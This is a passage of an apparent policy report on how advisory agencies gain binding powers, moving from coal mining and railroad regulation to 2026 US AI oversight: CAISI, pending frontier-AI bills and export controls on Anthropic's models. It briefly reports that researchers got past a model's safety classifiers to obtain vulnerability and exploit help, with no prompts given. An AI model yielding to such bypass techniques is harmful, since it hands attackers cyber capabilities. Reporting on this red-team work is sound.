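*Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines*, the Russell Sage Foundation's study of the 1940 disasters, reports that the 1941 bill had been pending for two years. Inspectors could then enter mines and recommend repairs, but owners could ignore them. President Truman complained in a 1952 statement (Truman Library) that disasters had often followed "repeated and unheeded warnings". He signed the 1952 law but thought its procedures for appeals and delays might make enforcement impossible. The law also covered only the types of major disaster that had caused about 7 percent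 of coal mine deaths over the previous 20 years. Truman listed these defects so that the public would not mistake the law for a broad safety measure, which is the danger that the substitute view describes.

The best evidence for the first-step view is the limit on coal dust in the 1969 law. The Public Health Service, which often worked with the bureau, had studied Pennsylvania miners from 1928 to 1931 and recommended a maximum level of dust. In 1969 the bureau calculated that this equaled about 2 milligrams per cubic meter, and Congress made that figure the legal limit, to take effect within three years. Almost forty years had passed since the research, but because of it legislators didn't have to guess at a number after the Farmington explosion. The bureau also had a staff of inspectors to build on, which grew from 327 in March 1970 to about 1,000 by mid-1971.

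Coal mine deaths rose to 255 in 1970, then fell to 132 in 1973. Mine closures may explain some of the fall, but the death rate per hour worked also reached a record low.

The bureau had to wait 42 years for the power to order miners out of a dangerous mine. According to e-WV, an encyclopedia of West Virginia, the bureau came to focus on production, and coal operators' lobbying weakened each reform. But the delay is weak evidence that the bureau got in the way of a stronger law. As late as 1936 the Supreme Court held that mining was a local activity outside Congress's power over interstate commerce, so a binding law in 1910 might not have survived. The disasters might also have led to new laws even without the bureau. Its work probably did more to improve the content of those laws than to speed their passage.

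In 1973 the Interior Department moved mine safety enforcement from the bureau to a separate agency, because the bureau's job of encouraging mining could conflict with policing it. The enforcement agency moved to the Labor Department in 1977 and still exists. The bureau, which had kept the research, closed in 1996 after Republicans, who had promised to abolish it, won both houses of Congress. Breslin reports that outside reviewers had already considered it in decline because it served an industry with a poor public image and was part of a department increasingly focused on conservation. More than 1,200 employees lost their jobs, but the safety research moved to another institute.

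### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to stop railroads charging unfair rates. According to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act*, the law was a compromise that followed more than 150 bills over nearly twenty years. The commission was weak but not purely advisory. It could set aside an unjust rate but had no legal power to choose the replacement. A railroad that lost a case over a $10 rate could in principle charge $9.90 until someone complained again.

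In 1897 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Interstate Commerce Commission could not prescribe rates. Another ruling that year made it harder to stop railroads charging more for a short trip than for a long one. The commissioners wrote in their annual report that people should no longer look to the commission for "a protection which it is powerless to extend", as quoted in University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*.

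The 1887 law had also banned rebates, the discounts railroads gave favored customers, and Congress strengthened that ban in 1903. President Theodore Roosevelt then pushed for power over rates, and the Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set a maximum rate after a hearing had found against the existing one. Gordon's *Hepburn Act* notes that the bill met significant opposition only in the Senate. The act set no standard for a reasonable rate, which left the courts with considerable influence.

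The 1906 law did not follow a disaster. Farmers and merchants paid railroad rates on every shipment, so they knew what the commission's weakness was costing them, and the larger ones had enough at stake to organize. The commissioners' report may have helped too. Politicians find it harder to use a weak or advisory agency as an excuse for doing nothing when its own leaders say publicly that it can't do the job. But those leaders must be free to publish and willing to embarrass the politicians who fund them.

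### Two advisory bodies that closed

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members and gave it no authority over companies. The office studied subjects such as genetic engineering and usually laid out several options without recommending one. In 1995 the new Republican majority stopped its funding. The office cost only about $20 million a year, but closing it let members show voters that they were cutting Congress's own budget along with other budgets. Critics also complained that its reports took too long. The office had defenders in both parties, but few voters had heard of it.

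The Cyber Safety Review Board lasted about three years. The Department of Homeland Security established it in 2022, on President Biden's orders, to investigate major hacks much as the NTSB investigates crashes. The board had no power to subpoena evidence. In 2024 it published a report sharply critical of Microsoft's security. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. The administration did not need a vote in Congress because no statute required the board to exist.

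### How long agencies survive

An advisory agency can gain binding powers only if it lasts until Congress is ready to grant them. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) traced 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251, or 59 percent, had ended before 1998. He counted an agency as ended if it disappeared or if its name, location and functions all changed. In many cases another agency took over the work. He excluded bodies that only advised the government, though he included the Office of Technology Assessment.

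An agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president at its creation. The risk was also about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, since the agency's defenders were then less able to block its closure. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

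Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used nearly the same data to study insulation, meaning features that protect an agency from the president. He estimated the chance that an agency would survive for fifty years:

| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from normal White House budget review | About 60% | About 20% |
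| Regulatory function | About 48% | About 25% |
| Fixed terms for leaders | About 35% | About 25% |

Requiring a balance of political parties among an agency's leaders more than doubled its chance of lasting fifty years. More hierarchical agencies were about three times as likely as commissions to survive that long, but commissions with fixed terms and party balance did much better. These figures come from a statistical model, since the data cover only 52 years and few of the agencies were old enough to observe for fifty.

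Lewis's explanation is that a president can't easily pull an insulated agency away from what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to close it. He had to assume that insulated agencies behave this way, because nobody has a measure of policy that works across all agencies. Congress may also insulate the agencies it already values most, in which case they survive partly because of that support rather than because of the insulation. Lewis controlled for an agency's function and for divided government at its creation, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

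The Office of Technology Assessment was established by statute and was exempt from White House budget review, but it still closed. This fits Lewis's explanation fairly well, since insulation from the president does little to protect an agency when the opposition comes from Congress.

Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that an agency's risk of being closed doesn't simply fall with age. They argue that politicians close an agency only after they have learned enough about it, so one that has survived its first few years may still be closed.

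These results bear on the 0.1 chance of later binding powers in the supporter's calculation. That figure could reflect a 50 percent chance that the agency survives until the public pays attention and a 20 percent chance that it then gains powers. Raising the chance of survival to 75 percent would make the advisory campaign worth 28 instead of 24, before counting any later attempts. The median lifespan in Lewis's data was ten years, with agencies that still existed counted by their age in 1997. But the Interstate Commerce Commission gained real power over rates only after 19 years, and the Bureau of Mines took 31 years to get just the right to enter a coal mine.

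### Why some grew and others closed

The mining bureau and the railroad commission both dealt with recurring harms to people who could organize. Miners had a union, with former officers in Congress, and shippers had money at stake. Both agencies also kept running into the same obstacle. When a mine owner ignored an inspector's warnings and an explosion followed, the inspector could point to the exact power that was missing. The two bodies that closed mainly advised officials and had no comparable group outside government to fight for them.

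Whether an advisory agency gains binding powers may depend more on how often disasters recur than on the agency itself. Coal mines kept exploding, which gave Congress repeated occasions to strengthen the law. If the explosions had stopped in 1911, the bureau might have remained a research office however well it was run. For a danger that may produce one catastrophe with no smaller ones first, the mining pattern would offer little reassurance even if it held, because binding powers might come only after the catastrophe.

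Some advisory agencies neither gain binding powers nor close. The NTSB has lasted for almost sixty years without gaining power to regulate companies, partly because the FAA and other agencies already have it. Lewis lists the board among the agencies with party balance and an exemption from normal budget review. These features may help an agency survive without helping it gain power, since that requires somebody to want it to have more. An advisory body can also succeed by being replaced, as the temporary commission on product safety was when Congress created the CPSC.

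A few well-known bodies can't show how often advisory agencies gain binding powers, and Lewis left most advisory bodies out of his data. His results suggest that putting an agency into statute, as one bill would do for CAISI, helps it last, but they don't show that it makes the agency more likely to gain binding powers.

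## How government AI testing became voluntary, and how the US executive then restricted models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has lasted three years without a statute establishing it. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and within days the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, but his administration kept the institute and gave it its current name that June.

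Biden's order had also contained a binding rule. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to report the training of any model that used more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. That requirement ended with the order, while the office, which had no power to compel companies, survived.

### Two institutes that test by agreement

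The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they didn't provide for telling the public about the tests, and they didn't include every frontier company. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements by May 2026.

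The White House can also change who runs the center without asking Congress, which is the kind of control that Moe expects presidents to seek. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The officials would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

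Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of a government department and, like CAISI, tests models by agreement. Its budget is much larger than CAISI's, at about $80 million if ABC News's comparison is right. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to give the institute a legal basis and to make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to do so.

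The British delay counts against any explanation that depends on American veto points. A British government with a large majority can usually pass the bills it wants, and it faces no filibuster. Ministers may have worried about deterring American technology companies, or they may not have known what to require. The two countries have very different legislatures, but their testers ended up with much the same powers.

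### A bill that binds the center

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law. At the time, the government was in a dispute with Anthropic over two models it had ordered the company to restrict. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (House Science Committee, 2026) gives the center many duties, but companies can decline to take part in any of them.

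| The center must | Companies may |
|---|---|
| Set up a process for testing models for threats such as hacking and biological weapons | Sign an agreement or refuse |
| Evaluate American and foreign AI systems | Cooperate, or leave the center to test what is already on the market |
| Help develop standards for testing and security | Adopt the standards or ignore them |
| Assess whether companies are adopting them | Answer its questions or not |
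| Define, within 180 days, which systems matter for national or economic security | Offer their views |

The director may publish evaluations but doesn't have to. A separate clause confirms that the director gets no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

The most consequential clause in H.R. 9363 may be the one on information. If a company gives CAISI information for the center's work, CAISI can't publish it without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government may use it to regulate the company's related activities. A rule like this can encourage candor, as the ban on using the NTSB's conclusions in lawsuits does, but the FAA can still act on the NTSB's findings. If a company let CAISI examine a model and CAISI found that it could help someone make a weapon, other agencies might have to gather the evidence independently.

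The clause protects only the company that supplied the information. Read literally, it would stop the government from using Anthropic's own disclosures to regulate Anthropic, but not from using a rival's report about Anthropic's model.

The bill would authorize spending of $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, but Congress decides the actual amount separately. For 2026, it appropriated up to $10 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, more than the British budget, and another to remove a cap of 15 on the specialists the center could hire on special terms. He withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

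The second prediction was that supporters would get an agency created but opponents would shape much of its design. H.R. 9363 looks like a good example. Supporters would get an office that a president could no longer close unilaterally, while companies would get no obligations and a five-year expiry date. The bill includes several items from Moe's list of ways to weaken an agency.

But Moe's theory is about who asked for each clause, and the public record of the vote doesn't show that. No member voted against the bill, and its own sponsor thought the budget was too small. The best hint of a bargain came from the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, who favored more money but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He seems to have expected opposition later, perhaps from companies or from members who dislike spending. A committee vote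 is also only an early stage, and the prediction concerns bills that pass.

The bill offers somewhat more evidence that legislators were sincerely uncertain. It sets a deadline for the definition and requires a yearly report on the center's staffing gaps and on emerging dangers. But it makes the Commerce Secretary's study of whether the center needs more authority optional, and sets no date for it. Legislators who planned to add powers once they knew more would probably have required that study.

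### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On June 2 Trump responded to the new hacking risks by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and lets the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

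Developers of those models could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids. They could also choose those partners together with the government. The order gave NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role, so the testing center that already had agreements with the companies was not in charge of deciding which models the order covered.

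Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. It doesn't stop officials from using powers they have under other laws, which the order's general provisions leave intact. Section 3(c) is therefore not a promise that the government won't block a release, although many readers took it as one.

Some people doubted from the start that the review would stay voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) recalls that its author argued, when Trump signed the order, that it really set up involuntary preapproval. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights) points out that the order creates a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which is what a mandatory system would need most.

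### Eighteen days in June

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra filters, called classifiers, that detect and block dangerous requests about hacking.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. As worded, the order also covered the staff of Britain's institute, which had helped test Fable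 5's safeguards before the launch.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model would identify weaknesses in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which the company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

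Commerce eased the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to specific organizations and dropped the license requirement for foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, as Tech Policy Press reported. On June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable 5, and users around the world regained access the next day.

Fable 5's return is hard to reconcile with the official reason for the order, which was access by foreigners. Foreigners regained access after the addition of a filter that applies equally to Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued within days of the order that the government had wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and had used export controls because they were available. Lutnick's announcement supports this reading, since he said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according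 to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

### Whether the danger justified it

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the administration's side. He said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get past the safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. He also said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full abilities. If this is right, waiting for a new law would have been irresponsible. An official told Axios, as quoted by Transformer, that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own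 defenses.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow. It tested whether other models could find the software flaws from the Amazon report, and several weaker ones could. Every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, including small, cheap models that had been on sale for some time. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so people with access to the report could check it.

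CAISI should have been able to settle this. Anthropic reported that the center's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. When a congressional committee asked who had assessed the risk, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, also pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). So the company and the government both claimed CAISI's support, and outsiders had no published findings to check either claim against. In the delegation models, this is the worst kind of advice because nobody can verify it.

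The classified test in Trump's order wouldn't have settled the dispute either. It measures how good a model is at hacking, and everyone agreed that the underlying model was very good at it but disagreed about how well the filters held. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to score techniques for getting past filters. It would rate each technique by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to discover and to turn into a real attack. A shared scale would help, though companies would be writing the standard by which the government judges them, much as gene-splicing scientists helped write the NIH guidelines.

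### Old grudges and an old statute

Critics had another explanation for the order, which was the administration's feud with Anthropic. It began in early 2026, when the Defense Department tried to label the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over its contract for classified work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

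Hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because two weeks later the government restricted a model from OpenAI, with which it was on better terms. It did send Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, but OpenAI had been showing officials its plans for about a month, while Anthropic, by the government's account, had refused to act. That makes it hard to judge how much hostility mattered. If another company refused a similar request and also received an order, hostility would look less important.

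The legal basis was doubtful whatever the motive. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a license for a particular export, starting immediately and without public comment. The government had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But it is unclear whether anything leaves the country when someone in Paris types a question into Fable 5, because the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

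Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the authority plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks could count as such information. But he doubted that using a model remotely is itself an export. He noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't already cover it.

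Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. Commerce barred every foreign national, but the rule it cited concerns military intelligence users from a set list of countries. Its 2016 rules don't treat merely potential access to a technology as a release of it, and it has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The government's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enormous numbers of questions. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the program as an export of its source code.

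A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export-control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025 as it cut back AI regulation. A year later, the administration had to stretch an older rule to cover a danger it took seriously.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. A legally weak order can still work if it ends before a court can review it.

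### A request that companies can hardly refuse

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request, it released the model on June 26 to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

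Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's best model off the market. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also confirmed that Commerce had sent the Anthropic letter without an interagency review, which the rules didn't require.

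Companies may have other reasons to cooperate, such as government business or a say in who gets early access, and Just Security notes that industry often joins voluntary schemes out of self-interest. We can't tell how much of OpenAI's cooperation was due to the threat, but not all of it was, because the company had begun working with officials before the Anthropic order.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, provide computing power for government research, and report serious workarounds quickly. CAISI had no power to demand any of this, and H.R. 9363 wouldn't give it that power.

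The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but declined to publish it. Officials wouldn't disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Staff from the leading companies went through it at the White House that Tuesday. People familiar with the policy said it covers the top American models but exempts open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public couldn't find out, including which models it covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

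A government can reasonably keep a test of hacking abilities classified, since the questions would help attackers. But it can publish the review procedure, including how long a review takes, who decides and how to appeal, without revealing the questions.

The exemption for open-weight models also has a practical logic. R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that export controls work only where a physical chokepoint exists. Fable 5 had one, because it ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off by midnight. If people had already downloaded the weights, the same letter would have achieved little. The government therefore has the most power over companies that don't release their weights, which could give those companies a reason to release them.

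### Binding power without a new regulator

Congress did roughly what the theory predicts. With no mass-casualty disaster to respond to, a committee approved an agency that can test models by agreement and make recommendations. Two frontier AI companies still faced binding controls in 2026, but these did not come from a new agency. One company had to withdraw its best models within hours, and the other needed approval for its customers.

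The theory explains why legislators hesitate to create binding powers, and most of the obstacles it describes are in the legislature. Lutnick didn't need the support of 60 senators or a committee chairman, or even signatures from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licenses. In the condition s/48 > k, the political difficulty of acting, k, was far lower for him than for Congress, because earlier legislators had already overcome most of it when they passed the export laws for other purposes.

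The order of events fits the fifth prediction, that executives would restrict products under existing statutes before legislatures built new agencies. The cause fits less well, because the prediction was about sudden public attention, while the June order followed a private report from one company to alarmed officials. Biden's use of the Defense Production Act in 2023 is a second example of an executive applying an old law to a new technology, and his successor ended it as soon as he wanted to. Joseph Califano's reluctance to use the disease-control law on gene splicing is a counterexample. Whether officials use an old statute this way seems to depend a lot on who they are.

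CAISI and the export-control bureau somewhat resemble the NTSB and the FAA, but the bureau had no published standard for judging an AI model and no remedy between a voluntary request and a shutdown. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) makes this criticism and calls for a standard evaluation process with proportionate remedies. A regulator with a full set of powers could have required the new filter within a week and kept the model available to most users.

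The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. But it warns that secret approval could let an administration favor a company in which the president's family has invested, or give one party early access to a powerful model before an election. It offers no evidence that either has happened. The secrecy would create this risk under any president.

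### Did resisting a regulator backfire?

Anthropic was the company that suffered most, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models only days before the letter arrived. He wanted such decisions to be based on outside testing, with protections against political favoritism. When the order came, Anthropic repeated that it wanted the government to have this power, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Its case therefore doesn't fit the explanation that AI companies fought off a predictable regulator and got an unpredictable one as punishment.

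Not every statute would have helped. Commerce could have sent the same letter even if H.R. 9363 had already been law, because the bill doesn't address export controls. Even creating a strong new regulator would leave existing powers in place unless Congress also limited them, as the proposed FRONTIER Act tries to do.

Less predictable control can also be cheaper for companies. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $10 million. A statutory regulator that took 30 days to review every major release would cost the developer $300 million per release. Now suppose that without the regulator, one release in five is shut down for 18 days. That averages 3.6 days per release, or $36 million at the same daily cost. The developer would prefer the regulator only if a day of sudden shutdown cost more than eight times as much as a day of planned delay. If the developer could use 20 of the 30 review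 days for testing it would have done anyway, a sudden day would need to cost only about three times as much.

A sudden shutdown may well be that bad. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's account, and businesses that had built products on it lost those products overnight. Companies can plan for a 30-day review and warn their customers. But the calculation shows why a developer might complain about arbitrary control without lobbying hard for a statute, especially if it has good relations with the administration and expects a competitor to be the next target.

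In the older cases, companies accepted binding regulators when they expected something worse without one. Before June, a frontier developer could assume that if Congress did nothing, the government would leave its models alone. That assumption is now much harder to make, so more developers will probably come to support a law with published standards and a right of appeal. Anthropic has asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was vaguer, telling employees only that the company would work toward "a more sustainable approach", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

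## Designs for an AI regulator in bills from 2024 to 2026

Legislators began drafting laws for frontier developers well before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. Most of the drafts would have developers write and publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. They differ on who would check compliance, how the checking would be funded, and who could stop a model. Moe's theory is about choices like these, and successive versions of the bills show how legislators changed them.

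### What three state bills lost

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. Later versions covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophes, such as attacks on infrastructure that killed many people. A new Frontier Model Division would have collected their safety certifications, written guidance and charged fees to cover its costs.

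In July Anthropic asked legislators to remove the division and to bar the state's attorney general from suing over poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this in August. He removed the division but kept a nine-member board inside an existing state agency, with power to adjust which models the law covered. A board develops less expertise than an office with its own staff, so the change looks like one of the concessions on Moe's list. But Wiener may also have removed the division because it would have had less to do once the attorney general lost most of the power to act early, or because California had a large budget deficit that year.

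Despite the concessions, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so this objection can't have been decisive on its own.

SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, but the law doesn't set a safety standard for the framework to meet. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with earthquakes, fires and floods. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend that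 the legislature change them, whereas SB 1047's board could have changed that bill's definitions itself.

Newsom had asked a panel of experts for advice after the veto, and its June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and outside verification. The law includes the first two, but legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits before passing it, and it is unclear who asked them to. They may have chosen an emergency office to receive the incident reports in order to keep them from anyone who understands AI. They may also have wanted to save money, because the office already takes urgent reports at any hour.

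New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace most of the text with California's. In a deal with her that December, the sponsors gave up the ban on risky releases and accepted maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and charge developers for its costs.

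That department supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to inspecting companies that don't want to be inspected. The bargaining in New York weakened the developers' obligations but strengthened the agency that enforces them. This differs from Moe's account, in which opponents who can't block a bill weaken the agency.

Both states ended up with compulsory disclosure, the weakest of the binding powers, without an AI disaster. This counts against the first prediction, that a new agency gets only advisory powers when few voters are paying attention and the industry is united. The industry wasn't united over SB 53, though, because Anthropic endorsed it. Illinois lawmakers passed their own transparency bill, SB 315, in the spring of 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

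### From draft to bill in seven weeks

In early June 2026, Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the CAISI bill H.R. 9363, and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covers subjects from frontier models to the workforce, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

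On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part separately as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. Seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The table compares the June draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026; Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*) with the July bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

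| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| **Head of the office** | Director of CAISI, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints |
| **Money and hiring** | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, fees, and special pay for experts | No authorized budget or special pay; fees only to cover the cost of registering developers |
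| **Rules** | Mostly voluntary standards, plus a licensing scheme for evaluators | Binding rules on safety frameworks, evaluators and changes to models, due within 180 days |
| **Evaluators** | CAISI licenses them; developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue hire them | The Under Secretary licenses them; only "very large" developers have to hire them |
| **Power to stop a model** | No emergency power in the summary; attorneys general can seek injunctions | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
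| **State laws** | Overrides laws aimed at model development, for three years | Overrides laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

Between June and July, the sponsors added an emergency power to the bill and removed its budget. The emergency power looks like a response to the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, which arrived about a week after the draft came out, but the sponsors could also have added it to satisfy critics who thought the draft was too weak.

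### A regulator in one line

The FRONTIER Act creates its main regulator in the definitions, which define "Under Secretary" as the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". No section establishes an office for the Under Secretary, whereas the June draft required the Secretary to establish CAISI within 60 days and appoint a director within three months after that.

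Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, rules for licensing evaluators, and criteria for deciding when a changed model needs a new report. The Under Secretary would also have to build a confidential system for incident reports and review every report that developers sent. If the Secretary took 90 days to fill the post, only 90 of the 180 days would remain.

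The bill sets a long list of deadlines but authorizes no money to meet them, which would help anyone who wanted the law to fail. Congress sometimes funds programs without authorizing a budget first, so the office might still get money, but it would depend every year on the Secretary and on the committees that write spending bills.

The bill shows signs of hurried drafting. Several clauses refer to lettered subsections of the definitions, but those subsections are numbered. Another clause fines developers for violating a subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and requires nothing of developers. The drafters probably meant the next subsection, on keeping records. The bill also has the Secretary appoint the Under Secretary, although other under secretaries of commerce need Senate confirmation. This may be left over from the June draft, which had the Secretary appoint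 CAISI's director.

Haste explains a wrong letter better than it explains the loss of $300 million, because the drafters could have copied the June wording. Obernolte may have left CAISI out because his other bill already covered it. But if Congress passed both bills, the Under Secretary might have to collect facts that companies had already given CAISI, because H.R. 9363 limits how that information can be used.

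### Evaluators and the companies that pay them

A weak office would also delay the bill's main check on developers. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator with a federal license, to judge whether their precautions are adequate. This duty begins up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an evaluator that can take on a client, so developers would never have to hire one if the office issued no licenses. If the office finished its rules on the last permitted day and issued a license that same day, developers could still wait until about 18 months after the law passed.

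Trahan's office defends the use of private evaluators in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), arguing that they are more agile than a federal regulator. But a developer might choose a lenient evaluator, since it both picks and pays the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an evaluator's license if models it verified turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. An evaluator with doubts therefore has good reason to put them in writing. The threat of losing its license has to be the main deterrent to leniency, because the bill protects evaluators from nearly all lawsuits.

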